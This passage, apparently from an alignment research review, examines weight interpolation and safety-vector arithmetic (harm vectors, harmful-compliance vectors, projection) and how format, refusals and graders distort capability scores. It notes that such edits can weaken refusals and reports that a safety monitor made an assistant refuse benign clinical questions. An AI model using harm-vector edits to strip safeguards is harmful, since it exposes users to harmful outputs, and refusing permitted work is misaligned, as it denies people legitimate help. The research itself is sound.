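| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Qwen's capability is nearly constant between λ = 0.2 and 0.9. Under SLERP, its MMLU-Pro score stays between 44.6% and 45.8%, BBH varies by about a point, and GPQA varies by less than a point. But its ToxiGen score also stays at about 58%. If ToxiGen is the measure of alignment, all the models in this range are equally aligned, and fine-tuning them on harmful data would repeat the same experiment. Qwen's entire ToxiGen gain comes in the last tenth of the path. Gemma makes about two-thirds of its gain there, and its score barely changes before λ = 0.6.

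ToxiGen probably did not measure alignment. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* as a dataset for detecting hate speech, and in EleutherAI's version of the task, the model only classifies a given text as hateful or not, without writing any text itself. If Hu and colleagues used that version, the score is the model's accuracy at this classification.

This would explain why Gemma stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from λ = 0 to 0.5. A model that gives every text the same label scores that label's share of the dataset. If one label makes up 43.2% of the texts, the other makes up 56.8%, which is close to Qwen's plateau. The sharp rise at the end would then show that the instruct models can tell the two kinds of text apart, which is a capability. It would not be direct evidence of whether the models in between write toxic text.

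WMDP also measures knowledge, even though it appears in a safety table. Its curve resembles MMLU-Pro's, rising two or three points partway along and falling again at the instruct model. Hu and colleagues take the small range as evidence that mixing doesn't release dangerous capabilities much beyond those of the base model. They add that the public can already download the base model, so any mixture is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

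That last claim is too strong. On their own measures, Qwen's mixture at λ = 0.6 is slightly worse than the base model on both tests. More importantly, a mixture may follow instructions much better than the base model without gaining the instruct model's refusals. Such a model could be more useful for causing harm even if it has no new knowledge.

On the Qwen path under SLERP, IFEval rises from 35% at λ = 0.2 to 57% at 0.9, so the mixtures behave more like an assistant even where ToxiGen is flat. A researcher who wants a range of alignment from this path therefore has to measure the kind of alignment the experiment is about, using text the models write. If that measure also jumps between λ = 0.9 and 1, the useful intermediate models lie in that interval, which this sweep did not sample.

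## Adding, negating and projecting out safety vectors

The paths described so far run between two versions of the same model. Researchers also take a vector from one pair of models and apply it to a different model, usually to restore safety that the model lost during fine-tuning for medicine, mathematics or another use. Scaling the edit gives a series of models that differ in safety and could serve as the intermediate models in a susceptibility experiment. Most researchers who propose such an edit claim that it hardly changes capability, but few test this well.

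### The operations

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Add a safety vector | θ_new = θ_ft + γ(θ_safe − θ_unsafe) |
| Subtract a harm vector | θ_new = θ_ft − λ(θ_harm − θ_start) |
| Project an update onto a subspace | ΔW_new = UUᵀΔW |
| Project an update away from a subspace | ΔW_new = (I − UUᵀ)ΔW |

Here θ_ft is the fine-tuned model that needs repair, and θ_harm is a starting model that has been trained on harmful answers. ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to one weight matrix. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and I is the identity matrix.

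Adding a safety vector and subtracting a harm vector can be the same edit. If the unsafe model in the first formula is the safe model after harmful fine-tuning, the safety vector is the harm vector with its sign reversed. The important choice is which two models to compute the vector from. A harm vector made by fine-tuning on a few thousand harmful answers contains little besides harmfulness, unlike a vector from a base model to an instruct model.

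Projection keeps part of an update and deletes the rest. Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the safety subspace is the first axis. Projecting onto the subspace leaves (3, 0), and projecting away from it leaves (0, 4).

### Why these edits can change capability

For a small step along a vector s, the loss on some skill, such as mathematics, is approximately:

L(θ + λs) ≈ L(θ) + λgᵀs + ½λ²sᵀHs

The gradient g gives the direction in which the mathematics loss rises fastest, and H describes how the loss curves. The term gᵀs measures how much the safety vector s overlaps with g. If s points partly in a direction that matters for mathematics, even a small step changes the score. The last term depends on the length of the step and usually raises the loss even without any overlap. With gᵀs = 0.02 and sᵀHs = 0.08, the loss rises by 0.02 at λ = 0.5, by 0.06 at λ = 1 and by 0.20 at λ = 2.

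A safety vector can also encode instruction following. Subtracting such a vector makes the model worse at answering in the requested form, and adding it to a model that already follows instructions repeats much of the same training. Projection deletes everything stored in the directions it removes, including any domain knowledge.

### Subtracting harm

The approach began with a toxicity experiment by Ilharco and colleagues. They made the harm vector by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on internet comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, which raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting that vector gave 0.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the obvious alternative, did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

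The random-vector control makes this a good test of whether the vector's content matters. The only check on capability was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is a weak test. Perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, an increase of 0.03 in loss, which is slightly more than the 0.02 suggested earlier as a limit for loss barriers.

In their image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues tried values of λ up to 1 and chose the largest one that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on the control task, so the 2.6-point drop in control accuracy mentioned earlier is partly a result of that rule. The change in target-task accuracy within that limit is more informative. The average fell from 64.8% to 19.0% with the negated vector but only to 60.9% with a random one, although both left control accuracy at 72.9%.

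RESTA, a method from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), adds a safety vector to fine-tuned models to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. The paper tests it on versions of Llama-2 fine-tuned for several domains. On CATQA, a set of harmful questions, the average unsafety score fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for models trained with small added modules and from 22.2% to 4.3% for fully fine-tuned ones. The paper claims little or no loss of performance. An independent rerun, described below, measured capability in newer models.

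In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) keep the largest 10% of a harm vector's entries, set the rest to zero, and subtract the result from a model's weights. They then shift the model's activations towards those it has when reading safe answers. The edited Llama-2-7B chat model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of AdvBench's harmful requests, down from 19.8%. For Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 61.0% to 24.2%.

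| Model | Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | MMLU | 46.9 | 45.6 | −1.3 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | HellaSwag | 78.6 | 77.1 | −1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | ARC | 53.0 | 51.6 | −1.4 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | MMLU | 62.0 | 60.1 | −1.9 |
| WizardMath | GSM8K | 82.0 | 81.0 | −1.0 |
| LlamaMath | GSM8K | 25.6 | 24.7 | −0.9 |

(MMLU is the older, four-option version of MMLU-Pro, and HellaSwag tests common-sense sentence completion.)

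Every score in the table falls, although Hazra and colleagues caption these results as showing no degradation. Mistral's 1.9-point drop on MMLU is unlikely to be due to chance if they used all of the test's questions, which number about 14,000. The subtraction probably causes most of the MMLU loss, since they found that it gave nearly the same score without the activation step. Llama-2's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 16.4 points. That gain shouldn't offset the drops, because TruthfulQA is closer to a measure of honesty than of capability.

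Hazra and colleagues also varied how much of the harm vector they kept. MMLU scores fell significantly as they kept more of it, as one would expect if a larger edit disturbs more of the model. A larger edit also didn't always make the model safer. Subtracting the whole vector from Llama-2 raised its AdvBench rate slightly, from 19.8% to 21.7%, while subtracting the trimmed vector lowered it to 12.9%. They did no hyperparameter search, so a different λ might have reversed that ranking.

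### Separating safety from instruction following

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, try to remove instruction following from a task vector before using it. They start from three versions of a model: the base model, the instruct model and a version of the instruct model fine-tuned for a task. For each layer, they compute two differences from the base model and the cosine similarity between them:

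τ_instr = θ_instruct − θ_base

τ_comp = θ_ft − θ_base

One method gives layers with high similarity a low weight in the task vector τ = θ_ft − θ_instruct, on the assumption that these layers mainly handle instruction following. One version ranks the L layers from most to least similar and multiplies the rank-r layer's part of τ by r/L.

The similarity score may not measure what it is meant to. Because τ_comp = τ_instr + τ, τ_comp and τ_instr are almost parallel in any layer where τ is small relative to τ_instr. If τ is perpendicular to τ_instr, for example, the similarity is 0.995 when τ is a tenth as long as τ_instr and 0.71 when they are equally long. The method may therefore favour the layers that fine-tuning changed most, whatever those changes do. Comparing τ with τ_instr directly would avoid this.

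The published merging results are still encouraging. Chen and colleagues added vectors for harmful compliance, mathematics and coding to the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a higher rating meant the harmful-compliance vector had worked.

| Method | Harmfulness | Perplexity | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 3.76 | 11.9 | 82.4% | 61.6% |
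| Layer weighting | 3.79 | 10.4 | 84.3% | 62.8% |

Layer weighting does slightly better on every measure. But the weights r/L average about one half, so it also takes a smaller step than plain addition with the same coefficients. Chen and colleagues would need to run plain addition with smaller coefficients to show that choosing the right layers matters. With only the harmful and coding vectors, however, plain addition did better on HumanEval, scoring 48.8% to layer weighting's 47.6%. The method is meant to protect instruction following, but none of these tests measures that directly, as IFEval would.

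Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, deals with the problem when making the vector. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another copy to show its opposite, then use the difference between the two:

s = θ_positive − θ_negative

If both copies learned the same answer format and style, those changes should largely cancel. A benign fine-tune used as a control path serves a similar purpose, but here the correction is part of the vector. Fierro and Roger report that weight steering often changes behaviour further than activation steering does before general capabilities degrade. They are claiming a better trade-off, which implies that capability still falls when the vector is strong enough.

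### Projection and the rank-one adapter

Safe LoRA works on LoRA adapters, the small add-on weight files that many developers publish instead of whole models. It estimates a safety subspace once from a safe reference and projects the adapter's update onto that subspace.

A comparison in *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Applying Safe LoRA to adapters trained for professional fields such as medicine and law reduced attack success only from 71.4% to 53.7%. Knowledge retention was 65.6 out of 100. That score measures how closely the repaired model's answers to harmless questions resemble the original adapter's, so both lost knowledge and changes in style lower it.

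The comparison puts Safe LoRA at a disadvantage because the adapters were attached to pretrained base models, which had no refusals to restore. Arazzi and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. The result shows that projection can change a model's answers a great deal while adding little safety, but it doesn't show how much Safe LoRA reduces accuracy on the aligned models it was meant for.

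Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use a direction v of length 1 to strengthen safety instead of filtering an update:

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

To find the direction v, Han and Takahashi average the model's activations on harmful prompts, subtract the average on benign prompts and rescale the result. Their edit multiplies the component of a layer's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. Related edits can weaken refusals, so they plan to release their adapters in stages.

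They extracted v once from each instruct model and applied it to public fine-tuned versions of that model. Their main setting uses a separate direction in each layer. The safety and general scores both run from 0 to 100, and the general score is the mean of MMLU and BBH.

| Fine-tuned versions | Safety change | General score before | General change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
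| 4 of Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | 22.0 | +0.7 |
| 4 of Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | 23.1 | +1.6 |
| 4 of Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | 43.0 | −2.5 |

The zero change for Llama-3.2-1B is almost no evidence that capability stayed constant. Guessing on MMLU's four options would give 25%, so a guesser would average 12.5 across MMLU and BBH even if it failed every BBH question. These models average 7.3, so many of their replies probably contained no answer that the graders could accept. Han and Takahashi call the general score a weak measure for the smallest models and rely on the larger ones for evidence about capability.

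The larger models' scores changed in opposite directions. Each model was tested on about 800 questions, so sampling error alone could shift the average of four models by roughly a point. The 1.6-point gain is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and the 2.5-point loss is only somewhat stronger evidence of harm. The Qwen models also refused more harmless requests after the edit, which could explain part of their loss.

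Han and Takahashi's other experiments give some support to both terms in the loss approximation. The benign prompts used to find v included questions like those in the capability tests, so subtracting their average may have pushed v away from ordinary problem-solving. When Han and Takahashi used general instructions instead, one Qwen model's general score rose by 1.8 rather than falling by 0.9. This suggests that the overlap with the test questions had been reducing its capability, though the safety gain also shrank, from 4.6 to 1.6 points.

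A stronger edit, with λ = 1 and one shared direction used throughout the network, raised safety in the small Qwen models by 12.2 points but lowered the general score by 12.8. The main setting, with λ = 0.2, raised safety by 3.5 points and the general score by 0.7. The stronger edit also changed more of the network, so the drop in the general score can't be attributed to λ alone.

Han and Takahashi also ran RESTA on the eight Llama-3.2-1B models. It raised safety by 5.9 points and lowered the general score by 0.5. The models' general scores were already below chance, so the small drop is no better evidence that RESTA preserves capability than the zero change is for their own adapter.

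### A correction for each model

Arazzi and colleagues argue that no single safety vector can repair every model. For each of eight professional domains, they trained one adapter on domain data alone and another on the same data with safety examples mixed in. The difference between the two adapters is that domain's safety vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety vectors of different domains had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028.

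The vectors may have more in common than this suggests. As with the Tülu pair, each difference also includes random variation between two training runs, which lowers the similarity. If a shared component made up 17% of each vector's length and the rest were unrelated, the average similarity would be about 0.028. A weak shared component could still affect behaviour substantially, and RESTA's results suggest that one vector can help several models.

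Their alternative is a neural network that takes an unsafe adapter's weights and outputs safer ones. The two main versions they trained are a flow-matching network that makes small changes and a multilayer perceptron that makes large ones. A router mixes the two for each weight matrix. In the table, attack success and accuracy are averages over seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The step lengths come from a separate analysis of fewer models and are relative to the distance from the unsafe adapter to its safely trained counterpart.

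| Method | Step length | Attack success | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated adapter | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Flow matching | 0.23 | 30% | −0.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.19 | 13% | −23.0 |
| Router | Not reported | 13% | −3.7 |
| Safety data included in training | 1 | 1% | −2.8 |

The perceptron and the router reach the same level of safety, but the perceptron lowers accuracy much more. It gives adapters from every domain nearly the same weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, which removes most of their domain specialization. Arazzi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to refusals of harmless questions, so latent capability may have fallen by less than the 23-point drop in accuracy.

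Across sixteen combinations of model and method, larger steps correlated with lower knowledge retention (ρ = −0.91). Steps that pointed more accurately towards the safe adapter correlated with lower retention just as strongly, so a more accurate direction doesn't prevent the knowledge loss that accompanies a large step.

The models behind the router's average also differed widely. Accuracy did not change for Gemma-2-9B but fell by 8.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the accuracy changes match whole numbers of answers out of 160, so each model probably answered only about 160 questions. The standard error for Gemma is 2.34 points, so its reported change of zero is compatible with a true loss of four points.

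### Which checks could support "no loss"?

| Operation | Model | Alignment change | Capability measure | Capability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract toxicity vector (Ilharco and colleagues) | GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs 4.8% → 0.8% | Perplexity | 16.4 → 16.9 |
| Add safety vector (RESTA, rerun) | 8 Llama-3.2-1B versions | Safety +5.9 | MMLU and BBH | −0.5 |
| Subtract harm vector and shift activations (Hazra and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | Attack success 19.8% → 6.2% | MMLU | −1.3 |
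| Same | Mistral-7B | Attack success 61.0% → 24.2% | MMLU | −1.9 |
| Project onto safety subspace (Safe LoRA) | Domain adapters | Attack success 71.4% → 53.7% | Similarity to original answers | 65.6 out of 100 |
| Amplify safety direction (Han and Takahashi) | 4 Llama-3.1-8B versions | Safety +1.3 | MMLU and BBH | +1.6 |
| Same | 4 Qwen3.5-27B versions | Safety +5.6 | MMLU and BBH | −2.5 |
| Translate weights, router (Arazzi and colleagues) | 7 models | Attack success 70% → 13% | Accuracy on domain questions | −3.7 |

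None of these checks establishes that capability stayed constant to within two points. Hazra and colleagues come closest, because they used several standard benchmarks and all their reported drops are under two points. But those results support only the claim that the loss was small. Mistral's drop was 1.9 points, so even a small sampling error could mean that the true drop was more than two.

Arazzi and colleagues have the best design because they compare answers with known correct ones, report standard errors and include an adapter trained safely from the start. With ten times as many questions, their standard errors would shrink to about a third, small enough to test a two-point margin for some models. Perplexity and similarity to earlier answers can reveal serious damage, but neither can show that a model still solves the same problems.

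### Going past the trained model

ExPO, a method that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, extrapolates the step from a supervised model to its preference-trained successor:

θ_new = θ_pref + α(θ_pref − θ_sft)

This is the position λ = 1 + α on the path between the two. Zheng and colleagues report that the extrapolated models often beat the trained ones. But on the path from base to instruct for Gemma-3-12B, scores fell steadily above λ = 1 and collapsed by λ = 2.

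These results are compatible because the experiments use different vectors and choose the step size differently. ExPO's vector covers only preference training, which is often short, while Gemma's covers everything after pretraining. If the preference vector is a tenth as long, α = 0.5 moves the weights a tenth as far as going from λ = 1 to 1.5 along Gemma's vector. Zheng and colleagues also chose α with a reward model, so they report a favourable step size, whereas the Gemma sweep includes every position tested.

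ExPO's main results also use a different measure, automated judges' ratings of reply quality. If preference training stopped before it had fully changed the model's style and helpfulness, a further step in the same direction could improve those ratings while mathematics or knowledge declined. Researchers who want to use models above λ = 1 therefore need capability scores at each value of λ. They should also report the distance moved in weight space, because the same λ can produce very different changes on different paths.

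## How format, instruction following and refusal distort capability scores

A model gets credit for a written answer only if it attempts the question, puts the answer where the grader can find it, and is right. Its score is therefore a product of three shares:

score = share attempted × share of attempts with an extractable answer × accuracy among extracted answers

Alignment training can change all three, but only the last says much about ability. Suppose accuracy stays at 60% while alignment training makes the answers easier to extract and adds a few refusals:

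| Model | Attempted | Extractable | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 70% | 60% | 42.0% |
| Aligned | 95% | 98% | 60% | 55.9% |

The score rises by almost 14 points with no change in ability. It is just as easy to miss a real loss of ability. If accuracy had fallen to 45%, the aligned model would have scored 41.9%, and capability would have looked constant.

On the Gemma-3-12B path that Hu and colleagues swept, the MATH score rose from 16.3% to 55.8%. If format alone caused this rise, the formula implies that the grader found an answer in at most 29% of the base model's replies (16.3/55.8). The prompt contained four worked examples to imitate, so a rate that low seems unlikely, and part of the rise is probably new skill.

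### Why accuracy among extracted answers is not enough

Ignoring the missing answers and comparing accuracy on the rest doesn't reliably correct the scores, because the missing answers are rarely a random sample. Suppose a base model would score 90% on 50 easy questions and 30% on 50 hard ones, or 60% overall, if the grader could extract every answer. Its responses to hard questions tend to ramble, so the grader extracts 45 easy answers but only 25 hard ones. At the same accuracy rates, 48 of these 70 answers are right, which is 68.6%.

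Now suppose the aligned model can answer exactly the same questions correctly and gives every answer in a readable form. Its accuracy among extracted answers is 60%, a fall of 8.6 points, while its score has risen by 12 points, although its ability is the same. Comparing the two models only on the 70 questions that both answered readably gives the right result here, but it leaves out half of the hard questions, where a difference in ability might appear.

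Bounds avoid guessing about the missing answers. Let r be the share of all questions with an extracted answer and c the accuracy among them. Counting every missing answer as wrong gives the lower bound, and counting every one as right gives the upper bound:

rc ≤ accuracy with every answer readable ≤ rc + (1 − r)

In the first example, the base model's accuracy lies between 42.0% and 72.0%, and the aligned model's between 55.9% and 62.8%. The change could be anything from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 21.

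The width of that range is the sum of the two models' missing shares. The bounds alone can therefore show that capability stays constant to within two points only if the missing shares add up to less than four percentage points. Few base models come close to this without help from the prompt. The bounds also assume that the grader reads the extracted answers correctly.

### Answers the grader misses

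The best measurement of missed answers comes from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), which studied 7-billion-parameter base models and versions of them trained by RLVR, mostly on mathematics. Papers often report that such training also raises scores on general knowledge tests. Lyu generated answers from both versions of four models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, then graded the same text twice. One grading used answer extractors copied from public code, several of which look first for an answer in a LaTeX box, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematics. The other used a single extractor that also accepts an answer stated in ordinary text.

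With the public extractors, the trained models scored 22.5 points higher than their base models on average. With the single extractor, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. The base models usually stated an answer but did not box it. Among replies with a readable answer, 26.6% of the base models' replies and 58.3% of the trained models' replies contained a box.

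The result holds up under three checks. When other language models read a sample of the replies in place of Lyu's extractor, the format share was 77%. It was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. Lyu's main figure covers only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, a selection that could favour large format effects, but including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowered the share only to 75%.

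However, the 82% figure is not a reliable correction factor. Lyu applied the box-first extractors to benchmarks where the extractors' own repositories do not use them. The choice of public extractor changed the reported gain by a median of 15 points on the same text. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both versions boxed nearly all their readable answers, and extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain. Format also explained little of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe.

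The remaining 4.0-point gain is also uncertain. Lyu's extractor found answers in 87% of the base models' replies and 88% of the trained models', so the bounds run from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 16. The true gain is probably much closer to 4 points, because the language-model readers' figure of 77% implies a gain of about 5.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points on MATH-500 under strict grading but only 3 under lenient. Lyu also cites a 2025 essay by Chandak and colleagues, who compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement-learning papers with official scores. They argue that part of the reported gains came from evaluations that scored the base models too low, partly because of answer format and parsing.

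One way to measure the effect of format is to train on format alone. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) includes a control that rewards a model for using the right answer format, whether or not the answer is correct. This training raised one model's scores on five benchmarks by between 0.2 and 6.1 points, so a format correction estimated on one benchmark may be badly wrong on another.

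A model's failure to stop generating text can also distort its score. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B ran to Lyu's limit of 2,048 tokens on almost every question, and Lyu's extractor could not reliably read its answers. If a small step in λ makes such a model produce a stop token, its score may jump even though it could already answer the questions.

Graders can also err in the base model's favour. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, graded MATH-500 answers with both a standard grader and an alternative, Math-Verify. A model got credit for a problem if any of its 20 attempts was right.

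| Model | Instruct minus base, standard grader | Instruct minus base, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

For Qwen3-14B, switching to Math-Verify raised the instruct model's score by 6.4 points and lowered the base model's by 3.6, nearly eliminating the ten-point difference between them. The standard grader had probably rejected some correct answers and may have accepted some wrong ones. Either grader could be wrong, but a difference that depends this much on the grader is poor evidence about ability.

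### Chat templates and worked examples

In 2021, Askell and colleagues found that prompt format affected Lambada scores more than their alignment prompt did. The alignment prompt also did not make the models less sensitive to format.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the chat template from that of training. It tests six base models and their instruct versions on MMLU, running the instruct versions both with and without the template. It takes the most probable answer letter as the model's choice, so neither refusal nor answer extraction could affect the score.

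| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% |

On average, instruction tuning added 3.7 points and the template another 1.1. The template's effect is uncertain because the test may have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If so, the template added only about three correct answers per model on average. All six models improved with the template, so the direction of its effect is more believable than the size.

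The gain from instruction tuning is larger, and in four of the six models it exceeds a two-point equivalence margin even though answers were scored by likelihood. Instruction tuning may have added knowledge, but the base models may also have been worse at recognising what the question required, because the prompt contained no worked examples.

Worked examples can have a much larger effect when the model has to write its answer. Munjal and colleagues found that, with no examples, the base version of Llama-3-70B solved 90.8% of GSM8K problems, 32.7 points more than the instruct version. With eight examples, the base version scored 95.4% and the instruct version 91.5%. For Kimi-K2, the gap shrank from 31.2 points to about 2.

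Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruct models rely on particular prompting patterns. But it is hard to believe that Llama-3-70B's instruct version is unable to solve about 40% of these grade-school problems, even in 20 attempts. A grader that didn't recognize how the model usually states its answers would produce the same result, and the worked examples would fix this by showing the model the expected format.

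The comparison also used different decoding methods for the base and instruct models. Munjal and colleagues started each base model attempt with a different likely first token, then always took the most probable next token. For the instruct models, they sampled at random. This difference could account for some of the gap when the prompt contains no examples, but it can't easily explain why eight examples nearly close the gap.

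The results on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, need more caution. The scores for the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3-3B, two unrelated models, are identical in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

### Refusals on benchmark questions

MMLU and GPQA contain harmless questions on subjects where safety training makes models more likely to refuse. Biology, chemistry, virology and computer security make up about 7% of MMLU. If a model with 72% accuracy refused a quarter of these questions, its score would fall by about 1.3 points. Refusals could lower a GPQA score more, since more than half of its questions are on chemistry or biology.

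A safety system can lower capability scores without changing the model's weights. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) built a monitor, a separate small model that reads a conversation and adds safety instructions for the assistant. With the monitor, Qwen3-4B's MMLU score fell from 72.1% to 71.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.7% to 68.3%. The losses were mostly in professional law and medicine. The monitor sometimes mistook a question about a clinical case for a real request for medical help, and the assistant recommended a specialist instead of answering.

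The assistant's weights did not change, so its latent capability could not have changed either. The effect is small, but the monitor was designed to avoid unnecessary refusals, and less careful safety training could lower scores more.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still answer benchmark questions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-4B trained with a reward for safety alone. This training raised its refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test made up mostly of harmful requests, but its GPQA score barely changed, from 41.7% to 42.0%. Researchers therefore need to count refusals on the capability benchmark itself.

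### Longer reasoning and first-token choices

Instruction tuning often teaches a model to reason at length before answering, which can raise its score without adding any knowledge. Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode that users can turn on or off without changing the weights. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, turning it on raises the GPQA score from 41.7% to 55.9% and the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 19.1% to 65.6%. If models along a path write progressively longer reasoning, their scores may rise for the same reason. Giving every model the same token limit does not remove this effect, because a model that stops early won't use the extra tokens.

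Longer answers can also lower a score. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a model with a reward that increased only with the number of words. Its ROUGE-L score on a collection of language tasks fell from 34.9 to 7.4. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so extra words lower the score, much as they do under F1.

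The model's answers were too long and also wandered off topic. But when Kim and Seo rewarded length only on open-ended questions, and rewarded similarity to a reference answer on the others, the score stayed at 34.9 and judges still preferred the model's replies more often than before training. So the apparent alignment tax depended heavily on whether the reward encouraged long answers to questions that needed short ones.

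Likelihood scoring avoids problems with length, but it usually compares the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token, and an instruct model may be about to write "Sure" instead. Suppose the model gives 97% probability to conversational openings, 1.6% to B and 1.0% to C. The grader records B, but the model might choose C after writing "Sure, the answer is". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier evidence that first-token probabilities are a poor guide to an instruct model's accuracy. They reduced the problem by starting the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token.

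### Testing one reported drop

Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with safety training by reinforcement learning. It scored 63.1% on MMLU, 9.0 points below the original model's 72.1%, which they describe as a loss of general capability.

Missing answers alone could explain the drop if the share of questions with a readable answer fell by 12.5% (63.1/72.1 = 0.875), or one question in eight. A change of answer style can easily cause a fall that large.

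Refusal probably explains little of it. Even if the model refused every question on biology, chemistry, virology and computer security, it would lose only about 5 points. The developers also penalised refusals during training. On their own safety test, the refusal rate outside thinking mode fell from 12.9% to 5.3%.

Format is a more plausible explanation because the model also became worse at following instructions. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, its score for following earlier instructions fell from 49.3% to 29.0%. A model that fails to follow such instructions may also fail to answer with a single letter when asked.

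The developers' own tests suggest that the loss of ability was smaller than 9 points, at least outside thinking mode, where GPQA and AIME each fell by 0.9 points and the coding score rose by 1.3. In thinking mode, all three scores fell, with GPQA down by 4.7 points. None of these benchmarks covers the same material as MMLU, so the model may still have lost some knowledge. Format probably caused most of the 9-point drop, and extraction rates on MMLU for both models would show whether it did.

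### Which benchmarks are most exposed

The scoring method matters as much as the questions. This ranking, from most to least exposed, is a judgement based on the effects above:

| Rank | Benchmark and scoring | Main sources of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IFEval | Instruction following is what it tests; stop tokens |
| 2 | GSM8K without worked examples | Answer extraction, stop tokens, prompt format |
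| 3 | MATH | Boxes and LaTeX, differences between graders, length of reasoning |
| 4 | GPQA with written answers | Answer extraction, length of reasoning, refusals in biology and chemistry |
| 5 | MMLU-Pro with written answers | The same, but with a smaller share of sensitive questions |
| 6 | BBH with written answers and worked examples | Answer extraction, though the examples show the expected form |
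| 7 | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA or BBH with likelihood scoring | Chat template, first-token mismatch |

TruthfulQA does not fit into this ranking because its main problem is what it measures. A model can avoid repeating falsehoods because it has more knowledge or because its answers are more cautious. The monitor that slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's MMLU score raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.9% to 42.2%, and since the weights were the same, the gain did not come from new knowledge. In one case, the model's answer without the monitor was that all Hispanics speak Spanish, and its answer with the monitor was that they do not all share a language.

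Alignment does not always raise the TruthfulQA score. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL scored only 34.8%. Askell and colleagues found that putting TruthfulQA examples in the prompt helped much more than their general alignment prompt, so familiarity with the test matters too. The score therefore depends on knowledge, caution and prompting, and a change in it doesn't show which of them changed.

IFEval has a similar problem, because Askell and colleagues' definition of a helpful model includes attempting the task as asked. If a study counts IFEval as capability, successful alignment will look like a change in capability. IFEval scores can also swing between almost identical mixtures, as they did along the Qwen2.5 paths. Researchers should report both tests separately and leave them out of the capability average.

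### Is following instructions a capability?

Many people would object that following instructions is itself a capability. A model that can work out the answer but cannot put it in the requested form is less useful, and it will break software that depends on that form. Some instructions are also hard to follow. For example, keeping a document consistent through several rounds of edits takes memory and planning, and a model can attempt this and still fail.

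This view is right when the question is how useful a model will be in practice, or when a later experiment depends on the skill, such as one where the models must complete long tasks with many constraints. In these cases, correcting the score for format would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

In the susceptibility experiment, however, an initial difference in format matters much less than one in knowledge or reasoning, because the harmful fine-tuning will give every model the same answer format anyway. Askell and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to format might be regarded as an alignment problem. On that view, a model that becomes less sensitive to format has become better aligned, and it would be a mistake to count the improvement as capability.

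If the gap between two models' scores closes with a few worked examples, or after a short fine-tune that teaches every model the same format, the lower-scoring model probably had the ability already. Eight examples closed most of the GSM8K gap in Llama-3-70B. A gap that remains is more likely to be a difference in capability.

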